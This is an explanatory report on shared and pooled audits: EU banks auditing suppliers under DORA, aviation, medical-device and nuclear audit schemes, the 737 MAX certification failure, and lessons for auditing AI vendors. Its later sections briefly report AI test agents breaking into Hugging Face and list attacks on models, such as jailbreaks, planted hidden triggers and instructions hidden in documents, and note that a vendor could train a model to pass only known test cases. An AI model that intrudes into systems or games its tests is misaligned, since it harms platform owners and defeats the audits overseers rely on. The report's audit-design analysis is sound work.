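EIOPA noted that the act requires appropriate independence, but did not rule on whether an auditor approved by the supplier's general meeting would be independent enough. Under its reply, 20 banks can send one team instead of 20, but each bank's management body must still decide whether that team is examining the right things for its own bank.

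### How Luxembourg's banks audited LuxTrust

LuxTrust supplies electronic identities and signatures that Luxembourg's banks use. In *DORA* (June 2026), the country's bankers' association, ABBL, described how several institutions had audited LuxTrust together.

1. Several financial institutions that depended on LuxTrust agreed to a single external audit of its main services, and ABBL helped to coordinate them.
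2. One of them acted as lead bank and represented the others. It gathered their expectations and organised the request for proposals, in which audit firms bid for the work.
3. The participants settled on a common scope, limited to areas that mattered to more than one client.
4. The consultancy Wavestone carried out the audit.
5. LuxTrust went through one audit process with its customers' auditor, in place of several that would have covered much the same ground.

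The lead bank seems to have been essential. Without it, LuxTrust would have had to negotiate with every customer, and Wavestone would have had several clients with different instructions. The lead bank organised the tender, so the customers rather than LuxTrust probably chose the auditor, which avoids one of the weaknesses that Raji and colleagues found in third-party audits.

Anything that mattered to only one bank fell outside the common scope. For example, if one participant had connected LuxTrust's service to its own old payment system, Wavestone could have reported that the service was sound, but the connection might still have been unsafe. Under DORA, that bank would have to check the connection itself.

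ABBL's account draws on the participants, quoting a bank, LuxTrust's chief executive, Wavestone and ABBL's own staff, all of whom are pleased. They mention lower costs and deeper coverage but give no figures. ABBL does not name the lead bank or state how many institutions took part, what Wavestone found or whether LuxTrust changed anything. The account is good evidence that competing banks can agree on one auditor and one scope, but it provides no evidence that the pooled audit found more than separate audits would have.

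### Auditing the large cloud providers

The largest cloud providers were harder to persuade than LuxTrust, a small company in a small country that could hardly ignore its customers. According to the Deutsche Börse speaker, the exchange operator told an American provider that it wanted to conduct a full audit, which was "not compatible with their culture". After workshops with the providers and the German regulator, Deutsche Börse and other institutions founded what became the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG). Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks joined later. The group had over 40 members at the time of the talk, and the HashiCorp transcript describes yearly audits of all three providers it covers.

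AWS says it completed its fifth annual audit with the group in 2023, which would put the first in about 2019. The next audit ran from February to December 2024. AWS says the group's member auditors worked on site for that audit at two locations, one in Europe and one in North America. Unlike in Luxembourg's arrangement, the customers' own auditors did the work. Both audits are second-party in ISO's sense.

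The criteria came from the Cloud Controls Matrix, a public list of security controls for cloud services. The auditors examined, among other things, how AWS protects customers' data, limits what its most privileged users can do, responds to security incidents, manages changes to its systems and oversees its own suppliers. The audit covered only selected services and still took most of a year.

AWS published no findings, but its announcement quotes the group's audit coordinators praising the company's "outstanding technical leadership". It is odd for auditors to publicly praise a company they have just examined, though this doesn't show that the audit was lenient. Customers outside the group can read the praise but cannot learn of any faults the auditors found.

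South Korean financial firms also joined in a pooled audit of Google's data centres and controls, with auditors from the Korea Financial Security Institute. Google Cloud calls a successful audit a critical requirement before those customers could move their systems to Google, so the company stood to gain new business by agreeing. Members at a forum of the IIA, the British institute of internal auditors, heard that a pilot audit of Google had covered its full scope with "significant savings" over separate audits, though the published summary has no figures. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) describes Google's 2020 audit with the CCAG, which was entirely remote because of the pandemic.

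American banks have jointly asked cloud providers for disclosure, which is less intrusive than an audit. The American Bankers Association and two other finance bodies drew up common expectations of what providers should disclose, such as how each service is built, what other services it depends on and what evidence there is of testing. They sought comments from AWS, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Some providers publicly embraced the recommendations and others adopted them quietly, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Disclosure is cheaper than an audit, but customers still have to trust much of what the provider tells them without being able to check it.

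In Europe too, banks have had to keep bargaining with suppliers over audits despite having a legal right to them. In 2025, after DORA came into force but before regulators had identified the suppliers they considered critical, Risk.net ran the headline *Dora delay leaves EU banks fighting for their audit rights*.

### Supervisors who examine suppliers together

On 18 November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, named 19 critical technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they used the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. DORA's criteria are the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the institutions that depend on the supplier, how far they rely on it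 for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Indirect reliance also counts, so a company can qualify through subcontracts even if few banks deal with it directly.

Each critical supplier has a lead overseer, the authority responsible for the largest share of its customers' assets. If a supplier's customers were banks with €10 trillion in assets and insurers with €4 trillion, the banking authority would lead. The lead overseer can demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. Under Article 40 of DORA, a joint examination team helps with this work. Its staff come from the European authorities and the national supervisors of the firms that use the supplier, so the examinations are joint audits. According to the policy forum Eurofi (2026), the ECB contributes a dedicated group of staff, and the system has been fully operational since January 2026.

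It is too early to tell how well the teams work, and their reach outside Europe is uncertain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that supervisors might still have limited control over American cloud providers, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries. DORA tries to deal with this by allowing financial firms to use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical.

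The United States has examined banks' technology suppliers for much longer. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal banking agencies examine work that a contractor does for a bank as if the bank had done it itself. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency jointly examine the most important suppliers. Under guidance the agencies issued in 2012, a bank can see the report on its supplier if it was already a customer at the time of the examination, but not if it is still choosing a supplier. The reports can therefore help a bank supervise a supplier it already uses, but they can't help it avoid choosing a bad one.

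The supervisors' work does not replace the bank's own in either system. An EU bank whose cloud provider has passed an inspection must still manage its contract, its own incidents and its plan for leaving the provider.

### What an employer or a school lacks

Much of this depends on conditions that the buyer of an ordinary AI tool does not have.

| Condition | EU bank | Employer or school buying an AI tool |
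|---|---|---|
| Audit rights in the contract | Required for critical or important functions | Usually only what the vendor offers |
| A regulator behind the right | Supervisors can press the bank, and can inspect critical suppliers directly | New York City requires employers to obtain a bias audit, but its rule puts no matching duty on the vendor |
| Organised customers | Bodies such as ABBL and the CCAG | Rarely a group that can run a tender or send auditors |
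| Agreed criteria | A public matrix of controls | Few settled standards |

The most important gap is the lack of a contractual right to audit. Employers could partly fill it if all 20 asked for DORA's audit clause when their contracts came up for renewal, though the Korean example suggests that the best time to ask is before buying. A single school has little bargaining power, so a regional authority or purchasing group would probably have to take the lead bank's role. Employers and schools would also need to comply with competition law when discussing a common supplier.

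Even a bank may lack these rights for the hiring tool in the example, because the tool probably does not support a critical or important function. Losing it for a month would hardly threaten the bank's services. A credit-scoring model that decides thousands of loans a day is much more likely to support such a function. If the bank does have the rights, DORA's wording would let it invite a retailer or hospital that uses the same supplier to join the pool, provided that the invited organization's own contract allows the audit.

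Another difference is that a weakness in LuxTrust's access controls concerns every customer in much the same way, while the results of a hiring tool or a sepsis alert also depend on the institution that uses it. Customers of such AI tools could sensibly pool the examination of whatever is the same for everyone, such as the vendor's training records, security and update testing. Each would still have to measure outcomes on its own data or contribute that data to a separate analysis.

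Another difficulty is that a model can change during an audit. If a vendor released a new version every quarter, an audit that ran from February to December would span three or four versions. Auditors of cloud services deal with changing software by examining how the provider controls changes. Auditors who took that approach with a model could learn whether the vendor tests each new version for bias, but not whether the current version is fair.

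### Pooled audits of AI services

No pooled audit of an AI service appears to have been published by early December 2026. The CCAG's 2024 audit of AWS may have covered an AI service, but AWS does not name the services audited.

Customers get a certificate instead. In November 2024 AWS obtained certification under ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. AWS says a follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. A bank could use this certificate under DORA if it met the eight conditions, but it could not rely over time on certificates and supplier reports alone. It would also need evidence of how well a model performs on its own customers, because a supplier can manage its AI carefully and still sell a model that performs badly on them.

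ISITC Europe, a securities industry trade body, has arranged for its members to use tools and testers from the company Genbounty to assess their AI systems. This is an offer rather than a completed audit. A-Team Insight points out that the assessor has commercial ties, which could cast doubt on its impartiality.

Supervisors are turning their attention to AI developers. On 31 July 2026, the three European authorities called for consistent supervision of the technology risks from the most capable AI models (ESMA, 2026). The statement creates no new legal obligations, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December, regulators signalled that DORA oversight could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

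OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 19 critical suppliers. Officials at the conference expected dedicated AI developers to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining. Under DORA, suppliers can apply for designation themselves, and the authorities have six months to decide. A designated developer would face inspections on behalf of the financial sector, but other users of the same model, such as employers and schools, would gain no right to inspect it.

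## One audit accepted by many: aviation, medical devices and nuclear supply

Banks that pool an audit commission it themselves, but organisations in aviation, medical devices and nuclear power often act on an audit that someone else arranged, sometimes before they had dealt with the audited company. Four schemes that work this way are well established.

| | IOSA | Nadcap | Medical Device Single Audit Program | NUPIC |
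|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Airlines | Aerospace suppliers | Makers of medical devices | Suppliers to nuclear plants |
| Who sets the criteria | The airlines' trade association | Buyers, suppliers and government staff, by consensus | An international standard plus five countries' rules | US nuclear regulations, turned into a checklist by the members |
| Who audits | Auditors approved by the association | Specialists assigned by a non-profit | Private firms recognised by the regulators | Staff of the power companies |
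| Who pays | The airline | The supplier | The manufacturer | The power companies |
| Who sees the report | Those the airline admits | The buyers who vote on accreditation | The five regulators | The members |

### IOSA, the airlines' audit

An airline that sells seats on a partner's flights (a codeshare) needs to know that the partner operates safely. Since 2003 it has been able to consult the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) instead of sending its own audit team. Members of IATA, the International Air Transport Association, must pass the audit to keep their membership. IATA (2026) reports 449 airlines on the public registry, 94 of them non-members, and 916 standards in the audit manual.

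If an airline fails to meet a standard, the auditor records a finding, which the airline must correct to join or stay on the registry. If it departs from a recommended practice, the auditor records an observation, which the airline does not have to correct. Partners can look up an airline on the registry, but the airline controls who reads its audit report. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses IOSA when approving foreign codeshare partners, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses it when authorising airlines from outside the EU, but both agencies still make the decisions themselves.

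Since 2022, IATA has been replacing the uniform audit with one tailored to each airline's risks. The 229 tailored audits in 2025 found on average twice as many failures as conventional audits, although they covered fewer standards. This suggests that the older reports, on which partners and regulators had been relying, omitted many failures. The increase does not mean that airlines got worse, because auditors who look where trouble is likely should find more of it.

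IATA runs a related scheme for ground handlers, the companies that load and service aircraft. The handlers pay for the audits, and the airlines pay a subscription to read the reports. In 2024, 21 airline groups reported that they had cancelled 446 audits of their own because of the scheme.

### Do audited airlines have fewer accidents?

In 2025, airlines on the IOSA registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). IATA (2023) reported a similar gap since 2005, with rates of 1.40 and 3.49. Registered airlines had 30 accidents on about 30 million flights in 2025 and the others had 21 on about 8 million, so chance is unlikely to explain even the single-year gap.

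The harder problem is that safer airlines may simply be likelier to join. Suppose well-run airlines have 0.7 accidents per million flights, badly run ones have 2.8, and each group makes half of all flights. If airlines with 80% of the well-run flights register, but only 20% of the badly run, the registered airlines will have a rate of

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 1.12,

and the unregistered ones a rate of 2.38. The audit would seem to halve the accident rate without having changed anything at any airline. Real airlines select themselves in much this way. One that cannot afford to fix its findings stays off the registry, and one that wants a large foreign partner has a strong reason to get on it.

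The two groups also fly different aircraft, though this explains less of the gap in their accident rates than it appears to. IATA says unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, which had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 1.03 for jets. But IATA's own totals imply that turboprops made at most about 45% of those airlines' flights. IATA's members, which are all audited, also did better with both types. They had 0.70 accidents per million jet flights and 1.08 per million turboprop flights, while the published figures imply about 2.2 and 7 for non-members.

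Where an airline is based could matter more than whether it is registered. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian ones 0.16, a far wider gap than the one between registered and unregistered airlines. The two regions also differ in their airports, national regulators and money. To isolate the audit's effect, researchers would have to track airlines before and after they joined, and compare them with similar airlines that joined later.

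If the registry reliably sorts safer airlines from riskier ones, an airline can use it to choose a codeshare partner, even if the audit itself makes no airline safer. A government that wanted to require the audit for every airline would need evidence that it improves safety. Similarly, twenty employers could use a register of audited hiring-tool vendors to choose a better one, but the register would not show that compulsory audits make the tools fairer.

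### Nadcap, where the buyers vote

Aircraft manufacturers buy parts that suppliers have welded, heat-treated or plated, and an inspector often can't tell from a finished part whether the supplier did the work properly. Manufacturers therefore used to audit their suppliers' processes, and several would often ask the same plant nearly the same questions. In 1990 they set up Nadcap, the National Aerospace and Defense Contractors Accreditation Program, under a non-profit called the Performance Review Institute (PRI).

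Boeing's *Nadcap Accreditation*, an undated set of answers from the programme, describes how Nadcap audits work. A task group of manufacturers, suppliers and government representatives writes the checklist for each process. PRI assigns an independent specialist, who spends two to five days at the plant. The auditor goes through the checklist and also follows actual jobs from contract to shipping, which tests requirements that only one customer has set. An audit cost $4,850 for two days and $7,150 for five, though these figures are probably old.

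For every failure, major or minor, the supplier must identify the root cause, correct it and take steps to prevent it from recurring. In a first audit, the supplier must prove that all corrections are in place, but in later audits it must do so only for major failures. If a fault may have affected parts already delivered, PRI alerts the customers immediately. The task group then votes on accreditation. The next audit takes place within a year, and good results can extend later intervals to 18 or 24 months.

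PRI was conducting more than 4,000 audits a year by 2010, according to Machinery's *Nadcap turns twenty*, and conducted almost 6,000 in 2018, according to an interview in Aerospace Testing International. Accredited suppliers reported 40% fewer customer audits on average, and one manufacturer reported saving $1 million to $5 million a year. In PRI's 2010 survey of 1,151 suppliers, 41% said they had reduced rework and 44% said fewer defective parts had reached customers. The survey did not compare them with unaccredited suppliers, which may also have improved. PRI also asked 198 aerospace workers whether Nadcap contributes to safety, and 69% said yes, but this shows only their opinion.

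The manufacturers still approve each new supplier themselves and keep the right to visit a supplier whenever they have concerns.

Suppliers can download the checklist for free and must audit themselves against it first. A PRI manager said in the interview that this should prevent surprises. Sharing the checklist makes sense for a furnace, because the way to pass is to control the temperature properly, but sharing an audit's contents would be riskier for an AI model. A vendor could safely see the criteria for a bias audit, but if it saw the exact test cases, it could train the model to pass only those.

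### Medical devices and nuclear parts

The Medical Device Single Audit Program serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. It began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017. One audit covers ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality management, and the extra rules of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. The regulators assess and recognise private auditing firms, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one of them. The auditors visit every year in a three-year cycle.

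The programme grades each failure from 1 to 5 by a formula.

- A first failure in a general part of the quality system, such as document control, scores 1.
- A first failure in a part that directly affects the device, such as design or production, scores 3.
- A repeat of a recent failure adds a point.
- The lack of any written procedure adds a point, and so does the release of a faulty device. The total stops at 5.

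A second lapse in design control that let faulty devices reach customers would therefore score 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The manufacturer has 15 days to submit a plan for each failure, and 30 days to prove it has acted on those graded 4 or 5. If the auditing firm finds a grade 5 failure, or more than two at grade 4, it must warn the regulators within five working days. An auditor of hiring tools could copy this formula, which gives clients less room to argue a serious finding down to a minor one.

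A manufacturer that sells in all five countries can host one audit instead of the several it might otherwise have hosted. The regulators rely on the result to different degrees. Canada requires the certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem and before it approves certain high-risk devices. Passing the audit does not mean that a device is approved, so a hospital could not use the result to judge how accurate a company's diagnostic AI is.

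Nuclear power companies audit their suppliers themselves. US plants may buy safety-related parts only from suppliers that meet 18 quality criteria in federal regulations. In 1989 the companies formed NUPIC, originally the Nuclear Procurement Issues Committee, to share the audits. A team normally audits each supplier every three years, using a common checklist. One member company leads the team, and others lend auditors and engineers. The lead company follows up findings until the supplier has corrected them. Members that sent no staff also accept the audit.

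Each member must then read the report and decide whether it covers what that member buys. If the team examined how a supplier makes pumps, a plant that buys the supplier's valves may need to do further checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds each plant responsible for its own parts, sends inspectors to observe some of NUPIC's audits, and also inspects suppliers directly. Of the four schemes, NUPIC comes closest to what the 20 employers could organise, because its auditors work for the customers. But the employers would have to find staff able to audit an AI vendor.

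### How many authorities came to rely on Boeing

Countries also recognise one another's approvals of aircraft. The aviation authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new design, and other authorities validate the certificate without repeating all the work. The best-documented failure of this system involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed after this happened, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

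Several authorities later examined the certification together and published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Readers can use that report and EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) to trace who relied on whom at each step.

1. Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf checked much of the design. Their unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised them had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.
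2. The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.
3. EASA, working under an agreement with the United States, concentrated on the novelties that had been pointed out to it, such as the engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled spoilers. Nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS as either new or critical.
4. Airlines bought the aircraft on the strength of these approvals.

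Foreign authorities continued to rely on the FAA after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself, and EASA adopted the order the same day. The second crash followed four months later. Foreign authorities had little other information because the rules on accident investigations restrict what participants may tell outsiders.

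Each party in the chain had reasonable grounds for trusting the one before it. For MCAS, both approvals relied largely on what Boeing had chosen to emphasise, even though they looked like two separate examinations.

### The joint review

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review in 2019. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The FAA specialists on the team had not worked on the aircraft's certification. The team met for four weeks in all and spent two of them reviewing certification documents that Boeing held.

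US export controls and the continuing accident investigations kept some information from the team. It never saw the contents of the briefings on MCAS that some FAA staff may have received, and it could not judge mechanics' training because it had no maintenance expert.

The main findings concern how a dangerous function got through a process that people had mostly followed.

- **Outdated documents.** Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it more aggressive. Some of the certification documents were never updated.
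- **Scattered information.** The description of MCAS was spread over many documents and went to separate groups. The team believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a further analysis, and that it would probably have exposed the danger.
- **A gap in the rule for modified aircraft.** The rule covered changed parts and any parts the changes affected. The sensor was neither, so it escaped fresh scrutiny, although MCAS now depended on it.
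- **Optimistic assumptions about pilots.** Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, in which time MCAS would move the stabiliser by 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees. The team found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind that figure, and several in which pilots took much longer.
- **A generous calculation.** The chance of a hazardous MCAS failure had to be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing counted a one-in-1,000 chance of being in the relevant flight conditions towards that target, so the system itself could fail 1,000 times as often. The team did not consider this a standard method.
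- **Pressure on the checkers.** There were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

The team did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use, but thought closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" along with Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness.

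The FAA commissioned the joint review and set its scope even though it was the main auditee, a weakness that Raji and colleagues also found in audits of AI. The findings were still critical, probably in part because the FAA did not require consensus, so no member could block another's recommendation. But readers can't tell whether one member or all 28 supported a recommendation.

### What the authorities did next

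EASA stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft and spent more than 20 months on its own review, including test flights and simulator sessions. EASA found that damage to one bundle of wires could also make the stabiliser run away, a danger unrelated to MCAS. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service in Europe. EASA also banned a type of high-precision approach because Boeing had not adequately tested what would happen if sensors failed during one.

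The wiring fault is good evidence for a second examination, but also a reason not to expect too much from one. EASA had listed the wiring rules among its points of focus when it first validated the aircraft, but approved it anyway.

Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* records that other authorities also made their own decisions about the aircraft's return. Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in American projects, and that the agency would now be more independent (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). He expected the extra scrutiny to delay approvals (Travel Weekly, *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*). In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over delegated work and required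 manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

Regulators continued to recognize each other's certification work after the 737 MAX crisis. In AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), EASA director Patrick Ky said that an agency with 800 staff could not examine every software analysis in detail, but had to see and validate everything critical to safety. In its MAX review, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator.

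Ky's division of labour is sensible, but it depends on who decides what is critical. Boeing largely made that judgement in the original certification. The joint review recommended that the FAA specialists who assess pilot training receive every difference between related aircraft, regardless of how important Boeing's engineers thought it was. An AI vendor's customers could similarly ask for a full list of changes since the audit, rather than only those the vendor considers important.

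### The argument for accepting someone else's audit

The case for recognition has four premises.

1. The relying party uses the same product that the auditor examined.
2. It uses the product in the same way and under similar conditions.
3. The auditor was competent, and free to examine whatever matters to the relying party.
4. Nothing important has changed since the report.

If all four are true, a second audit would mostly repeat the first, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. But the argument fails if any one is false. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 66%.

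For many institutions to rely on one audit, they must all be using the product that was audited. An airline knows which model of aircraft it owns, but an employer using an online hiring tool usually can't see which version scored an applicant, and the vendor may run different versions for different customers. In the sepsis studies, each hospital group had retrained Epic's model, so a report from Emory described a model that Michigan did not have. Vendors could solve much of this problem by stating the exact version and settings in the audit report and in every customer's records.

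The 737 MAX also failed the condition of same use. The assumption about pilots' reactions made no allowance for differences in training between countries, and foreign authorities that accepted the certificate accepted that assumption for their own pilots. US airlines, for example, can hire co-pilots only after 1,500 hours of flying, while some other countries set no such minimum.

AI systems vary far more in how people use them. One employer may let a hiring tool reject applicants automatically, while another has a manager read every application the same tool scores. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, begin with the 737 MAX and argue that AI audits pay too little attention to how a model interacts with the software and people around it. They screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found only 58 that focused on these interactions. Nearly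 two-thirds of the 58 proposed a new method instead of applying an existing one. An employer that wanted such an audit would have few tested methods to choose from.

When many institutions rely on one audit report, an auditor's mistake does more harm because they all repeat it. If all 20 employers accept one report, they save 19 audit fees. Three independent auditors miss far fewer flaws than one, so it would be prudent to spend two of those fees on second and third opinions about whatever could do the most harm.

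IOSA registration normally lasts two years, and NUPIC's audits are three years apart. If an AI model changes every quarter, a report on it would be out of date long before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

The four schemes cope with change because their auditors mostly examine an organisation's procedures, which change more slowly than its products. All 20 employers could reasonably accept a similar audit of their vendor's procedures for a year or so. Frequent audits and precise version records would also make it safer to accept a report on the model itself, but they would not help with differences in use, such as each employer's choice of cut-off.

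## What auditors need to see, and the risks of letting many of them in

Institutions that rely on someone else's audit need to know what the auditor could see. How much an auditor needs to see depends on the question. The 20 employers can learn whether their hiring tool selects fewer women by counting its decisions, but not whether the vendor knew about the gap before selling the tool. Deeper access lets an auditor answer more questions, but it puts more of the vendor's secrets at risk, and the risk grows with each institution that gets it.

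### Which access answers which question

| Question | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does a woman's name lower the score of an otherwise identical application? | Outputs |
| Could the model help with a cyberattack if a user got round its filters? | A version with the safeguards switched off |
| Does the model infer an applicant's sex when the application omits it? | Model internals |
| Did the vendor train the tool on the decisions of biased recruiters? | Training records |
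| How often do managers overrule the score? | Logs of real use |
| Did anyone report the problem before release, and what happened next? | Staff interviews, with documents to check them against |

Black-box access is enough for the first question, but it gives only weak evidence that a fault is absent. If an auditor sends the tool 3,000 varied applications and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar applications would expose a fault, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But the tool might give a top score to anyone who mentions a certain obscure college. If none of her applications mentions it, she will miss the fault however often she repeats the test, though she might find it in an afternoon with access to the training records.

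Refusals are also easy to misread. When a model declines to help with a cyberattack, the auditor learns that its safeguards worked on that wording, but not whether the model could have helped, which matters once somebody finds a jailbreak.

Auditors cannot test some systems through black-box access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. An auditor who could query only OpenAI's public products could not have tested that model.

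Auditors can do little with documents and data unless someone explains them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo exaggerates when he says a million documents leave an auditor as helpless as none, but staff can point an auditor to the few that matter. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which few institutions could manage alone.

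### Parts that belong to other companies

The hiring tool's vendor may rent the underlying model from a large AI developer. The vendor can then give an auditor access to its own code and records, but not to the rented model's weights. The employers have the score cut-offs and the logs of what managers did with the scores. To examine the whole system, an auditor would need permission from the developer, the vendor and the employers.

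Davis and colleagues found few tested methods for such audits in their review. They sort the audits by whether the auditor looks between components, between a system and its surroundings, or between several systems. Auditors typically assess whether the parts are compatible, whether anything is missing and who oversees the result. Of the 58 documents in the review, 20 concerned health care and only seven concerned hiring. Only 17 covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, although the database searches ended in November 2024. Davis and colleagues also found that auditors designed their audits around the information they could get.

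One example is Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. An auditor could have tested Claude's answers for months without discovering that risk, which would have been easier to find in the contract.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

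| Level | What it requires | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Testing that relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks, as well as how its systems behave | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
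| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's relevant systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to expose a company that is lying | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The top level is hard to reach because an auditor has to establish that nothing is missing. If a vendor handed over its training records but left out one embarrassing dataset, an auditor at the first level would probably never know. At the fourth level, the auditor might have to account for all the computing power the vendor had used, so that a hidden training run would show up as unexplained use. Brundage and colleagues say auditors may need records of how computing power was allocated, and they want developers to work with auditors and governments to try out methods for the two highest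 levels.

One proposal is to let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could summarise documents that no auditor sees, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary, which METR's experience suggests is unwise.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful to anyone relying on an audit, because two reports labelled "independent audit" may rest on very different evidence. The 20 employers would need the fourth level for a hiring tool only if they suspected the vendor of fraud.

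### The Access–Risk Matrix

Developers worry about what auditors might steal, break or lose. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out those risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, some from leading AI companies, and considered only closed models, whose weights are not public. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, though the paper carries a disclaimer that its views may not be Google's.

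The matrix covers eight kinds of harm:

- **theft**, by copying the weights or by training a copy on the model's answers;
- **reconstruction**, by learning enough about the training to build something similar;
- **manipulation**, such as planting a hidden trigger in the model;
- **safety bypass**, through jailbreaks or instructions hidden in a document;
- **accidental exposure** of confidential material;
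- **stolen credentials**, such as an evaluator's password;
- **lingering access**, which continues after the evaluation ends;
- **weaponisation**, the use of the model to do real damage, which can result from the others.

Hurel and colleagues rate a combination of access and harm as high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it makes the harm noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. They leave some combinations unrated.

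| Access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, stolen credentials | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | – |
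| System settings | – | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Safety bypass |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, stolen credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Connected tools | Lingering access | Safety bypass | – |
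| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass |

They conclude that permission to change a model is the riskiest kind of access, which fits the ratings. Their conclusion that queries and evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk fits less well, since each has a high rating and system settings have no high ratings.

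The ratings describe how much the access helps, so a developer cannot use them as probabilities. They also leave out how much damage a theft would do. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, because companies disclose few incidents. The matrix has no column for the flaws auditors will miss with less access. Hurel and colleagues argue for meaningful outside evaluation, but a developer who consulted only the matrix would find a reason to refuse every request.

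Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for every harm except manipulation. To guard against theft, the developer can keep the weights inside secure hardware, both sides can log and review every session, and the contract can require auditors to destroy their data afterwards. Passwords can expire automatically so that auditors don't keep access longer than they should. The paper makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, and both sides jointly responsible for most of the others.

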